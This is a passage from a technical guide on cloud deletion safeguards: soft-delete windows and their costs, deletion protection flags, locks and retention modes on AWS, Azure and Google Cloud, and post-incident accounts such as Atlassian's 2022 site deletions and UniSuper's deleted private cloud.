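Whether a soft-deleted resource's name stays reserved depends on the service. According to Microsoft, Azure Backup customers can create a new backup vault with the same name as a soft-deleted one and still recover the old vault.

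### What a longer window costs

Google, Microsoft and AWS generally charge for stored data at the normal rate until the recovery window ends. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* makes no distinction between live and soft-deleted files, and Azure Blob Storage and disks in the Recycle Bin work the same way. Google's formula for the extra cost is:

- extra cost = window length in months × gigabytes deleted × monthly price per gigabyte

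Suppose a company writes 1 TB (1,000 GB) of temporary files every day and deletes them a day later. Storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the list price Google used in its example for Standard storage in Iowa.

| | No soft delete | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data at any time | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 TB |
| Soft-deleted data at any time | None | 7 TB | 30 TB |
| Total cost per month | $20 | $160 | $620 |

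If a company stores one terabyte and replaces all of it every day, a soft-delete window of 7 or 30 days lets the deleted data grow to 7 or 30 terabytes. It then stops growing, because the oldest terabyte is removed each day as a new one is added. The company then pays 8 or 31 times as much for storage as it would without soft delete.

The cost depends mainly on how long files live before someone deletes them:

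- total cost ÷ cost without soft delete = 1 + (window ÷ lifetime of the file)

With a seven-day window, a file deleted after a year costs about 2% more to store than it would without soft delete, while a file deleted after an hour costs 169 times as much. Google could therefore turn the feature on for everyone and expect only a modest effect on most bills, though a minority of customers had good reason to turn it off.

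Google recommends a separate bucket without soft delete for temporary files that a customer could lose by accident with no effect on production. This works only if people put files in the right bucket, since an important file saved in the temporary one has no recovery window.

Instaclustr, a company that runs databases for its customers, turned off Google's soft delete on the buckets it manages. It said that it already keeps most of its backups for seven days, so customers can restore data their application has deleted, and that soft delete would add a charge. This reasoning doesn't address someone deleting the backup files themselves, which soft delete would make recoverable.

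Soft delete is sometimes free or nearly so. Google's colder storage classes have a minimum storage time, and the days a file spends soft-deleted count towards it. If a customer deletes a file from Nearline storage after 23 days, Google charges for 30 days anyway, so a seven-day window doesn't increase the bill. Microsoft doesn't charge for the first 14 days that Azure Backup keeps a deleted backup. A deleted key or secret takes up almost no space, and Azure generally doesn't bill for it because nobody can use it. This probably helps explain why Key Vault's default window is 90 days and Cloud Storage's is seven.

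Old versions in S3 can cost more than soft-deleted files because S3 stores each one in full and, by default, doesn't delete them. If a program changes one line of a 10 GB file every day, the customer is paying to store about 3,650 GB after a year, unless an expiry rule removes the old versions. The rule has to cover old versions explicitly. If a customer already has a rule that deletes files after a set time and then turns on versioning, they need a second rule to keep deleting those files permanently.

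### Duties to erase personal data

Privacy law can limit a recovery window even when a company can afford a longer one. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. Google's handbook lists applicable law among the factors that determine how long a soft delete lasts, and defines privacy as destroying data within a reasonable time after the user deletes it. It gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices, with little reason to go beyond 60. It also advises against lazy deletion in systems that must guarantee destruction by a deadline.

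The delays can add up when a company uses several of them. If an application keeps files in the trash for 30 days, then soft-deletes them for another 30, and its bucket has a seven-day window, a file lasts 67 days after the user first deletes it. Google's own clean-up and the expiry of its backups come after that.

Google doesn't let anyone purge a soft-deleted file early, which makes it harder to fix a window that is too long after a file has been deleted. Suppose a company promises to erase personal data within 30 days of a request, but has set a 90-day window on the bucket. Even if it deletes the file on the day of the request, the copy stays for 90 days. Shortening the window then doesn't help, because the change applies only to later deletions. The company has to choose a window that fits its promise before anyone makes a request.

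An ordinary delete in a versioned S3 bucket only adds a delete marker and leaves the existing versions in place. A company that handles an erasure request this way still holds the person's data until it deletes each version, or a lifecycle rule does.

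## Deletion protection flags and retention locks

A deletion protection flag blocks delete requests, but unlike a recovery window, it doesn't give anyone time to undo a deletion. If someone turns off the flag on a database in Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS) and then deletes the database, the deletion goes ahead as if the flag had never been on. Retention locks are stricter, and some can't be removed by anyone before a set date.

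### Flags on AWS

According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the web console at first turned on the RDS flag only when a customer chose the "production" option. It now does so for every new database. For databases that customers create with code, the flag is off by default, according to AWS's *deletionProtection*. In Aurora, an Amazon database system that groups servers into a cluster, the flag applies to the cluster, but people can still delete individual servers in it.

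AWS added a deletion protection flag to DynamoDB, its database service, in March 2023. While the flag is on, nobody can delete the table, even if a permission policy allows it (AWS, 2023). The flag is off by default to avoid disrupting customers' existing workflows and scripts, according to AWS's *How to use deletion protection to enhance your Amazon DynamoDB table protection*. A script that creates and deletes tables every night therefore keeps working, but an important table has no protection until someone turns the flag on. Users can turn the flag on or off for several tables at once in the console.

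EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, calls its flag termination protection. It is also off by default, and it covers only requests sent through the API. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* lists several ways a protected server can still disappear:

- Someone shuts the server down from its own operating system, and the customer has configured it to terminate on shutdown.
- AWS has scheduled an event that terminates the server.
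- Auto Scaling, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, removes it because it is unhealthy or no longer needed.

CloudFormation stacks have a flag, off by default, that makes requests to delete the stack fail. The flag also covers any nested stacks, which are stacks that belong to a larger one. However, according to AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted*, CloudFormation still deletes a nested stack if an update to the larger stack removes it.

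### Azure locks and Google Cloud liens

Azure customers can lock a single resource, a resource group (Azure's container for related resources) or a whole subscription. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two lock levels, "CanNotDelete", which blocks deletion, and "ReadOnly", which also blocks changes. Resources in a locked group or subscription inherit the lock, including any added later. A lock applies to every user, so even the owner has to remove it before deleting a locked resource.

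Azure locks cover only operations that manage resources, which pass through Azure's central management address, and not requests sent directly to the resource. With a ReadOnly lock on a database server, nobody can delete the server, but a program can still delete every row in its databases. Azure accepts either kind of request to delete a file share. If the storage account is locked, the management request fails but the direct request succeeds.

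Locks can also break routine work. Azure Backup keeps at most 18 restore points, and a CanNotDelete lock on the resource group it uses prevents it from deleting old ones, so backups start to fail. A ReadOnly lock on a resource group stops people from starting or restarting the virtual machines in it.

Google Cloud uses liens to protect whole projects. *Protect projects with liens* explains that nobody can delete a project while it has a lien. Customers usually have to add liens themselves, but Google places some automatically, for example when resources in other projects use an identity that belongs to the project.

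### Terraform's prevent_destroy

Terraform has its own version of the flag, a configuration setting called `prevent_destroy`. If a plan would destroy a resource marked this way, including to replace it, Terraform rejects the plan with an error. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* recommends the setting for databases and storage, which are hard to rebuild.

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` rule exists only in the configuration file. Terraform doesn't save it in its state or send it to the cloud provider. If someone deletes the resource's block from the file, the rule is deleted too and no longer protects the real resource. The rule also doesn't stop deletions made in the web console or by another script.

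AWS stores the RDS flag with the database, so it covers these cases:

| Mistake | RDS deletion protection flag | Terraform `prevent_destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a setting that makes Terraform replace the database | Delete request fails | Terraform rejects the plan |
| Someone removes the database from the configuration file | Delete request fails | No protection |
| Someone picks the wrong database in the web console | Delete request fails | No protection |
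| A script turns the flag off, then deletes the database | No protection | No protection |
| A program deletes all the rows | No protection | No protection |

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting and a provider's deletion protection flag work well together. With `prevent_destroy` set, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete the resource, before it has changed anything. The provider's flag blocks the deletion only when Terraform sends the delete request, and by then Terraform may have changed other resources.

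### Who can turn each flag off

| Flag | On by default? | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| RDS database | Yes in the web console, no in code | An identity that can modify the database |
| DynamoDB table | No | An identity that can update the table |
| EC2 server | No | An identity that can modify the server's attributes |
| CloudFormation stack | No | An identity with a separate permission for this setting |
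| Azure lock | No | An owner, a User Access Administrator or another role with permission over locks |
| Google Cloud lien | No, apart from those Google places automatically | An identity with permission to change liens, which includes project owners |
| Terraform `prevent_destroy` | No | Anyone who can edit the configuration file |

### The script that clears the flag first

Suppose a company runs a script every night to delete old test databases on RDS. One night the script fails, because a colleague created a test database in the console, where the flag is on by default. An engineer fixes the script by adding a step, so that it now sends two requests for each database on its list:

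1. Modify the database to turn off deletion protection.
2. Delete the database.

Some months later, a mistake in a naming rule puts the production database on the list. The old script would have failed and left the database running. The new script turns off the deletion protection flag, which may have been on for years, and deletes the database a few seconds later. The identity has permission for both requests because it needs them for the test databases, and turning the flag off causes no outage that might alert someone.

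The company now has to restore a snapshot or a retained backup, or hope that AWS support can recover the database. Turning the flag off on that one test database and leaving the script alone would have been safer. The script could also skip protected databases and send a list of them to a person.

The same mistake with a Google Cloud project would do less damage. Someone who removed the lien and shut the project down too hastily could still recover most of it within the 30-day recovery window, though perhaps not its storage.

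### Error messages that name the flag

Engineers often add the extra step because they see it in the error message. The message for a failed attempt to terminate a protected EC2 server includes the name of the attribute that blocks the request and an instruction to modify it. AWS's *Troubleshoot instance termination (shutting down)* gives the command. In Classmethod's *How to handle situations when you can't delete unwanted EC2 instances*, a 2026 post from a Japanese cloud consultancy, an engineer gets this error, finds the setting and unticks the box.

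Google's message works the same way. In *I cannot get rid of projects on google cloud*, Linda asked for help with two projects she could not delete. She had received a warning to remove the liens and try again.

Both of these people meant to delete the resource, and a message without the reason would have wasted their time. But someone who has picked the wrong resource gets the same instructions, and a program that tries to fix every error could follow them without anyone reconsidering the deletion.

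Flags probably work best on a small number of resources that people rarely delete. If a team has to clear a flag ten times a day, clearing it becomes routine. HashiCorp also advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly, though its reason is that the setting makes some configuration changes impossible to apply and stops `terraform destroy` from working.

### Wrong targets and cascades

The flag is most useful when someone doesn't realize their request affects the protected resource. AWS gives the example of a database administrator who means to delete a temporary table and deletes a production table instead. If only the production table has the flag, the request fails with an error about a protection the temporary table wouldn't have, which gives the administrator a good reason to check the name.

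Microsoft's *Use resource locks to protect resources* describes a lock as an additional step that keeps administrators from doing something they might not intend. A lock doesn't provide this protection when a script automatically removes it before deleting the resource.

Flags also help when deleting a container would also delete its contents. If one resource in an Azure group has a CanNotDelete lock and someone tries to delete the group, Azure deletes nothing in it, not even the resources without locks. On EC2, a request to terminate several servers can partly succeed. AWS gives the example of a request to terminate four servers, two in each of two availability zones (separate groups of data centres), when one server in the second zone has the flag on. AWS terminates both servers in the first zone and neither in the second, but still reports that the request failed.

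### Separating the two steps

A script that turns off the deletion protection flag and then deletes the resource will fail if its identity has permission to delete but not to turn off the flag. This restriction is easier to set up on CloudFormation, which has a separate permission for the setting, and on Google Cloud, which has one for liens. On RDS, the flag is one of many settings that the general modify request can change, so withholding permission to modify also stops the identity from changing the others.

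Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* warns that a project owner can remove the lien and then delete the project. Google recommends taking the owner role away from everyday users and making them request permission to remove a lien. A second person has to approve the request, and the permission expires after a set time, such as an hour.

Companies can also set an alert for when someone turns a flag off. Elastic, a security monitoring vendor, publishes a ready-made rule for RDS, *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* (2024). If a person turns the flag off on Monday and plans to delete the database on Tuesday, a colleague has a day to object. If a script turns the flag off and deletes the database right away, the alert would probably arrive after the deletion had started and would mainly help the team call AWS support sooner.

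### S3 Object Lock

Object Lock puts a retention lock on individual versions of a file in S3 and works only in buckets with versioning turned on. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, an ordinary delete request can still add a delete marker to a locked file, but a request to delete the locked version itself fails.

A customer chooses one of two modes. In governance mode, an identity with a special bypass permission can delete the version or change the lock if the request includes a header (an extra line of instructions) to override the lock. A script must add this header explicitly, but the web console sends it by default, so someone with the permission can delete a locked version there without any extra step. The console therefore has fewer safeguards than the command line, whereas it had more in the earlier examples of RDS databases and encryption keys.

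In compliance mode, nobody, not even the account's root user, can delete the version before its retention period ends. Nobody can shorten the period or change the mode, though people with permission can extend the period. AWS says the only way to delete the version early is to delete the AWS account.

Customers can also place a legal hold on a version. The hold has no end date, and it is much like a deletion protection flag because anyone with the right permission can remove it. The protection then ends at once unless the version also has a retention period.

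### Locks that start a countdown

A fixed retention period protects a file only for a set time after someone saves it. With a 30-day period, a file saved two years ago has no protection left. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced an alternative in September. The customer places an event hold on a file and chooses a duration. While the hold is on, S3 keeps the file locked. When someone releases the hold, S3 sets the end date:

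- end date = release date + duration

If the duration is 30 days and someone releases the hold on 1 November 2026, S3 keeps the file locked until 1 December, however old the file is. Shortening the duration first doesn't unlock the file sooner, because S3 never moves the end date earlier. AWS suggests making a 30-day event hold the default for a bucket, as a recovery window against ransomware (malicious software that attackers use to make data unusable and demand payment).

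This both blocks deletion and imposes a delay. In compliance mode, a script that released the hold would still be unable to delete the version for 30 days, whereas the script on RDS needed only two requests and a few seconds.

Releasing a hold causes no errors to warn anyone, because programs can still read the file during the 30 days. If the script also sends an ordinary delete request, the delete marker hides the file, and programs that need it start getting errors while the locked version can still be recovered.

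### AWS Backup Vault Lock

AWS Backup stores backups in containers called vaults. Vault Lock applies to a whole vault and has the same two modes as Object Lock. In governance mode, an identity with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. Compliance mode begins with a cooling-off period of at least 72 hours, during which people with permission can still change or remove the lock. After that, according to AWS, neither users nor AWS can change or remove it. The lock also blocks requests to delete backups during the cooling-off period, unless someone removes it first.

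The command that creates the lock has only one parameter that differs between the modes, the number of days in the cooling-off period. AWS creates the lock in compliance mode if the parameter is included and in governance mode if it is left out. Someone who copies the compliance example without reading about that parameter has three days to change or remove the lock before it becomes permanent.

A vault lock can also set a minimum and maximum retention period for new backups, and any backup job with a retention period outside that range fails. For example, if a company locks a vault with a maximum of 30 days but its nightly job is set to keep each backup for 35, every new backup from that job fails. Once the cooling-off period has ended, the company can't raise the maximum and has to change the job or use another vault.

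If the customer closes the AWS account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes the vault's contents, despite the lock. The customer can keep the backups by reopening the account within those 90 days.

A lock on a backup doesn't protect the master key that encrypts it, so if the key is deleted, a company can be left with a backup that nobody can read or delete.

Amazon's locks on individual disk snapshots have an optional cooling-off period of 1 to 72 hours, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts*. Without one, a compliance lock takes full effect immediately.

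### Azure purge protection

Purge protection in Azure Key Vault prevents anyone from permanently destroying a deleted resource until its recovery window ends. Without it, the subscription's owner or someone with the Key Vault Purge Operator role can destroy a soft-deleted key at once.

Microsoft says that nobody, including Microsoft, can turn off or override Azure's purge protection. There is no cooling-off period after someone turns it on. It is off by default, but most Azure services that encrypt data with a customer's keys, such as Azure Storage, require it. AWS customers get a similar guarantee automatically, because AWS requires a waiting period of at least seven days before deleting a master key.

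| Retention lock | Who can lift it? | When does it become irrevocable? |
|---|---|---|
| Object Lock, governance mode | An identity with the bypass permission | Never |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody, short of deleting the AWS account | As soon as someone applies it |
| Vault Lock, governance mode | An identity with sufficient permissions | Never |
| Vault Lock, compliance mode | An identity with permission during the cooling-off period, then nobody, short of closing the AWS account | When the cooling-off period ends, after at least 72 hours |
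| Azure purge protection | Nobody | As soon as someone turns it on |

### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an identity's credentials can turn off a flag, shorten a window or purge a deleted resource if that identity has permission to do so. AWS notes that governance mode still protects files when the stolen credentials lack the bypass permission, so it is important to give that permission to very few identities. If the credentials belong to an administrator, only a window that nobody can shorten protects the resource.

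Microsoft also notes that if one role can delete a key and a different, trusted role can purge it, no malicious employee acting alone can destroy the key immediately.

### The price of an irrevocable lock

A lock that nobody can remove also applies to data that the customer never meant to keep. Suppose a script writes 10 TB of temporary files to the wrong bucket, where the default retention period is seven years in compliance mode. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the price in the soft-delete example, storage costs $200 a month, or $16,800 over the seven years. In governance mode, someone with the bypass permission could delete the files the next day, after the customer had paid about $7.

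AWS warns that it will keep backups forever if their retention period is "Always" and they are in a vault when its cooling-off period ends. Retention locks can also cause problems under privacy law, because a company can't erase personal data from a file in compliance mode until the lock expires, which may be years after the person asked for erasure.

Typing an extra zero turns a 365-day lock into a ten-year lock. S3 customers can use a bucket policy to cap the retention period anyone can set, and AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode before using compliance mode.

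Vault Lock's cooling-off period is in effect a recovery window for the lock itself, and it helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. A company that learns about unwanted backups from its monthly bill will usually find out too late if it chose the three-day minimum. AWS accepts any length up to 36,500 days, so the company could choose 45 days and see at least one bill first, but anyone with the right permission could remove the lock during those 45 days.

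## Deletions that skipped the recovery window

A recovery window can save data only if the deletion goes through it. Deletions get past the window in several ways:

- Someone runs a tool in its permanent mode instead of its recoverable one.
- Someone sends a purge request, often to free up a name or get past an error.
- A tool skips the window by default, and nobody changes the setting.
- The backups belong to the resource and disappear with it.
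- The provider's own software deletes the resource, although the customer never asked for that.

The software company Atlassian has published an unusually full account of a deletion in permanent mode, including how long it took to repair.

### Two modes in one script

Atlassian sells Jira, which teams use to track their work, and a wiki called Confluence. Each customer has a site, which holds its products and their users, settings and data. In 2021 Atlassian finished integrating Insight, an asset-tracking app, into one of its products, and in April 2022 it set out to remove the old standalone app from the sites that still had it.

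Atlassian's engineers used an existing script with two modes, which the company's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, described in a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022). Staff used "mark for deletion" in everyday work, where they might want to recover something, and "permanently delete" when compliance rules required it. Someone ran the script in "permanently delete" mode by mistake.

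The script also had the wrong list of identifiers. The team that requested the removal was supposed to supply the identifiers of the app on each site, but it supplied those of the sites themselves. The API behind the script accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, whether an app or a whole site, without warning which it was about to delete (Atlassian, 2022).

| | App identifiers | Site identifiers |
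|---|---|---|
| "Mark for deletion" | Removes the old app, recoverably, as Atlassian intended | Probably takes whole sites offline, recoverably |
| "Permanently delete" | Removes the old app for good | Permanently deletes whole sites, as happened |

Either mistake alone would probably have done much less damage. Atlassian's review lists the miscommunication and the missing warning as the causes but leaves out the choice of mode, which Viswanath had mentioned two weeks earlier. The omission seems strange, since the mode determined whether anyone could easily reverse the deletion.

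### Checks that missed the wrong list

Atlassian checked the script in three ways before the large run. A colleague reviewed it, but the standard review covered which API the script called and how, not the identifiers. Engineers ran it in a test environment, where the identifiers did not exist, so the test could not show that they were wrong. Then they ran it on 30 real sites, and it removed the app from all 30 with no side effects. Atlassian had collected the identifiers for those sites before the miscommunication, so they were correct, unlike those for the next batch.

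In a forum thread where Atlassian (2022) posted daily updates, a customer objected to Viswanath's phrase "faulty script". He argued that the script had run exactly as instructed, and that the real failures were that the instruction was wrong and nobody had verified it. He was right about the script, but another reviewer might not have helped much, because a person reading 883 identifiers is unlikely to notice that they belong to sites instead of apps. A program could have looked up each identifier and stopped at the first that wasn't an app.

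### 883 sites in 23 minutes

The large run lasted from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April 2022. It deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers one after another, averaging about 38 a minute.

The first customer complained at 07:46. If the script was running at a steady rate, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had nearly 600 left. Atlassian's own monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions had gone through a standard workflow. The script had been finished for 52 minutes when engineers connected it with the complaint at 08:53.

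Atlassian kept immutable backups for 30 days and regularly used them to restore data that individual customers had deleted. It could also have restored every customer into a new environment, but it had no automated way to restore several hundred customers into a system that everyone else was still using. Each database held many customers' data, so engineers had to extract the deleted customers' data from the backups and put it back without disturbing the rest.

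Atlassian's engineers began by creating a new site for each deleted one. Each new site had new identifiers, so they had to update every record that used the old ones, both in many of Atlassian's own systems and in other companies' apps. This would have taken three weeks, so on 9 April they proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps.

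| | New site for each customer | Old identifiers reused |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | About 70, mostly one after another | Over 30, many at the same time |
| Time taken | About 48 hours for a batch | About 12 hours for a site |
| When Atlassian used it | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
| What it restored | 112 sites, with 53% of affected users | 771 sites, with 47% of affected users |

Atlassian restored the first customers' sites on 8 April and the last on 18 April. It reported on the forum that it had restored 49% of users by 13 April and 99% by 16 April.

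The script had also deleted site addresses and site administrators' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most of the affected customers couldn't use it to report the loss. Atlassian had to compile a list of contacts from billing records, old support tickets and other sources. It also needed more than 450 support engineers to check the restored sites by hand.

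Atlassian lost very little data. It restored most customers to a point five minutes before the deletion. For 57 customers it restored some databases to an earlier point by mistake, found this in an audit and then recovered the rest of their data. It met its target of losing no more than an hour of data, but the outage lasted two weeks and it missed its target for restoring service.

### Delayed deletion at Atlassian

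Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It promised never to delete customer data permanently without soft-deleting it first. It also promised that staff would test every such deletion on Atlassian's own sites, and rehearse the restore, before running it on customers' sites.

Later that year Atlassian reported that it had reduced the internal services that could delete sites and products to those that needed to, such as its customer support systems. It then announced Site Delayed Deletion, which it described as a 14-day suspension before a site is automatically deleted. During the suspension, users can't open the site, and its administrators see a notice and can ask for the site to be restored.

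If the April script had gone through this control, customers would still have lost access and presumably complained just as quickly. But Atlassian would have had 14 days to lift the suspensions, with the identifiers, contact details and data still in place. Its systems could already suspend and unsuspend a product, so making the deletions recoverable would have needed little new development.

Atlassian still gives customers 14 days to reactivate a deleted product with its data. *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, last updated in July 2026, explains how to do this and makes an exception for customers who have followed a separate process for immediate deletion.

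### The wrong request in an Azure clean-up job

Microsoft made a similar mistake in May 2023 with Azure DevOps, its service for software teams. Its engineers often take snapshots of production databases to investigate problems, and a daily job deletes the old ones.

A routine upgrade replaced the outdated code library that the job used. According to the post-incident report quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, the change was large and mostly mechanical, and it contained a typo. The typo made the job send a request to delete the server that hosted a snapshot database, instead of just the database.

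Microsoft first ran the new version internally without problems. As at Atlassian, the trial lacked the data that would have exposed the mistake, because the job only deletes snapshots past a certain age and the trial had none that old. When the upgrade reached customers in southern Brazil, one snapshot was old enough, and the job deleted the server hosting it, along with all 17 production databases for that part of the service.

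The outage lasted from 12:10 to 22:31 UTC on 24 May. Microsoft noticed it within 20 minutes but did not identify the cause until 16:04, according to TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*. No data was lost, but several things slowed the recovery:

- Azure customers can't restore a deleted SQL server themselves, and in this case the customer was another team at Microsoft. It took about an hour to bring in the Azure SQL team.
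- Some of the databases dated from before Azure offered a more widely replicated kind of backup. Engineers had to copy them to another region, which added several hours.
- The web servers kept restarting, and each restart set off a warm-up task of about 90 minutes. The few servers that were ready became overloaded, until Microsoft blocked all traffic so that the others could catch up.

WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023) reports that Microsoft fixed the typo, wrote a test that deletes snapshots from real Azure resources, and began putting locks on important resources. Microsoft also decided to keep future snapshots on different servers from the production databases.

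The last two probably depend on each other. Locking a server against deletion would also lock the databases inside it, which would have stopped the daily job from deleting old snapshots there. With the snapshots elsewhere, Microsoft can lock the production servers without blocking the job, so nobody needs a script that clears the lock every night.

### A blank field at Google Cloud

UniSuper, one of Australia's largest pension funds with more than 647,000 members, ran many of its systems on Google Cloud VMware Engine. This service gives a customer a "private cloud", a set of machines reserved for its own virtual servers. In May 2024 UniSuper and Google announced that one of UniSuper's private clouds had been deleted.

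Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's operators used an internal tool to set up the private cloud because the customer had particular capacity needs. They followed the company's procedures but left one field blank. The system filled it with a default that nobody knew about, a fixed one-year term, and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended.

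Google normally notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they requested. UniSuper received no notice because the blank field, rather than a customer request, triggered the deletion.

In effect, Google had scheduled a deletion a year ahead and nobody knew. Someone could have cancelled it at any time, but the private cloud worked normally until the last day, so nothing prompted anyone to look. A key that kept working until the end of its recovery window would cause the same problem. Google retired the tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion, but this did not remove the end date the tool had already recorded.

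UniSuper (2024) and Google first said that the fund had copies in two geographies and that the deletion had removed both. Google's later, more precise account describes a single private cloud in one region, spread across two zones, so both copies were probably inside the resource that the system deleted.

UniSuper's other private clouds survived, as did its Google account, its projects, and the backups it kept in Google's storage service in the same region. Google says those backups and another company's backup software made a rapid recovery possible. The joint statement instead credits backups held with another provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), written before Google's full account, concluded that the fund would have lost everything on Google Cloud without its outside backup. That now looks too strong because the backups inside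 Google Cloud also survived, although nobody could have counted on this in advance.

Staff from UniSuper and Google Cloud worked around the clock for several days to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. UniSuper announced that member services would start returning on 9 May but warned that they would at first show balances from 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024).

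Google has since corrected the system's behaviour and checked every other private cloud for the same hidden end date. It calls the deletion an isolated incident and reports no other affected customers. But the safeguards Google names (soft delete, advance notice and human involvement) did not stop this deletion, which started inside Google.

### Databases deleted because a key was out of reach

During a network failure on 29 January 2019, an automated Microsoft process had also deleted a number of customers' Azure SQL databases without being asked, according to a message to customers published in The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019). The customers had encrypted these databases with their own master keys, stored in Azure Key Vault, and the process was meant to react when a customer removed such a key.

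The message doesn't explain how the failure triggered the process. Most likely, the process treated a key it could not reach as one that someone had removed. Microsoft warned in its guide to the feature at the time that if a firewall blocked a database from reaching its key vault, Azure would drop the database within 24 hours.

Deleting the database did little for security, because a database is already unreadable without its key. Azure could have blocked access and waited, and a network fault would then have caused only an outage. Microsoft restored each database from a copy less than five minutes old, but customers lost any orders or other changes made in those minutes. They had to work out for themselves whether this affected other systems, such as a payment service that had already charged someone for a lost order. Microsoft waived several months of charges.

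### Shortcuts and defaults in tools

Customers can also skip a recovery window with their own tools, sometimes without realising it. CloudFormation deletes secrets with no recovery window by default. Terraform's plug-in for Azure has long had the setting `purge_soft_delete_on_destroy` on by default, so Terraform deletes a key vault and then purges it in the same run.

An engineer who knows that Azure keeps deleted vaults for up to 90 days could therefore run `terraform destroy` on the wrong configuration, try to recover the vault and find it gone. The purge fails if the identity running Terraform lacks permission to purge or if purge protection is on. A team that relies on Azure's recovery window should withhold that permission, turn on purge protection, or do both, whatever the setting in Terraform.

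These defaults suit people who repeatedly create and destroy test environments, because the old vault's name would otherwise stay reserved. But the same tool also manages production, where reserving a name for a few weeks does little harm.

Databases on Amazon's managed service have no recovery window to skip, so the customer depends on the copies that remain after the deletion. Skipping the final snapshot is easier in a script, because every snapshot needs a new name and someone has to clear out the old ones. Suppose a database has 30 days of automated backups, all in one region, and nobody has ever taken a snapshot by hand. The outcome depends on two options in the delete request:

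| Final snapshot | Automated backups | What the customer can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | Kept | The database as it was when deleted, or at earlier points until the backups expire |
| Taken | Deleted (the default) | The database as it was when deleted |
| Skipped | Kept | Earlier points, until the backups expire |
| Skipped | Deleted (the default) | Nothing, unless AWS support can help |

A script that skips the snapshot and leaves the other option unchanged produces the result in the last row. The customer may have paid for years to keep 30 days of backups and still have nothing to restore, because the backups, which were set up to protect against a bad edit or a broken disk, were deleted with the database.

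Someone who copies such a script from test to production probably won't notice, since the request succeeds in both places. A customer can guard against this by copying backups to another region or account that the script's identity can't access. Atlassian's backups survived its script in much the same way, but the customer contact details were stored with the sites and deleted with them.

### Whether permanent deletion has to exist

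Companies can't simply remove the permanent deletion mode from their tools. Atlassian had one because compliance sometimes required it, and privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. A company that finds it has stored a stranger's medical records may also not want administrators to be able to restore them for another 14 days.

These reasons justify having permanent deletion somewhere, but it doesn't have to be an option in the script that staff use every day. Legal deadlines usually leave time for a second step. Even Atlassian's "permanently delete" mode didn't erase everything at once, since the backups lasted another 30 days. If backups still include a suspended site, a 14-day suspension moves the last copy's expiry from day 30 to day 44. A company should check that delay against what it has promised its customers, but most erasure requests aren't urgent enough to need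 a one-step purge.

Services differ a good deal in how far they keep the two kinds of deletion apart:

| Tool or service | How someone asks for permanent deletion | What separates it from ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian's script in 2022 | A different mode of the same script | Nothing but the choice of mode |
| AWS Secrets Manager | An extra option in the ordinary delete request | Nothing, unless the customer writes a policy against the option |
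| Azure Key Vault | A second request, after the delete | A separate permission, and purge protection blocks it entirely |
| Atlassian products today | A separate process for immediate deletion | A different procedure |
| AWS master keys generated by KMS | Nobody can ask for it | A minimum wait of seven days |

Letting an ordinary delete request skip the recovery window through an option is the weakest arrangement, because one wrong word in a command can trigger it. If purging requires a separate request and permission, everyday scripts can run without that permission, so a mistake in one can't cause a purge. The few people who handle erasure requests can have the purge permission and use a tool that accepts only the intended kind of identifier.

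Atlassian now handles some of these cases by hand. Customers can request immediate deletion of their personal data, according to Atlassian's *Deactivate a subscription*. Enterprise plan customers who want to reset or delete a site must first email a sales team to be moved to a lower plan.

Recovery windows annoy people who have good reasons to delete quickly. *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, an entry in Atlassian's public list of feature requests, describes a customer who cancels and deletes a site, then finds it suspended or still open. The entry lists no workaround. It had seven votes, which suggests that few customers mind very much, though people who delete a site permanently may leave Atlassian without voting.

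Approval by a second person is harder to get right than a separate permission. Atlassian's script had a reviewer, but the reviewer needed a summary of the effect, such as "this will permanently delete 883 sites belonging to 775 customers". An approval step that shows only a command or a list of identifiers will probably let the same mistake through again. Deleting in small batches would also help, with a pause between them longer than the time it takes to connect a complaint with its cause, which was 67 minutes at Atlassian.

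None of this would have helped UniSuper, because nobody had requested the deletion and so there was nothing to approve. Google's notice depended on where the deletion came from, so an automatic deletion from an unexpected source bypassed it. Atlassian's rule that customer data must be soft-deleted first avoids that weakness if the system enforces it at the point where data is destroyed. Under such a rule, the private cloud would have gone offline at the end of its hidden term, UniSuper would have called Google within minutes, and Google could have switched it back on.

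## Whether mistakes are noticed before the window closes

Even when a deletion does go through a recovery window, the data is lost unless someone recognises the mistake in time. For a single deletion, the data survives if:

- D + R ≤ W

Here D is the detection delay, R is the time from recognising the mistake to starting the restore, and W is the length of the recovery window.

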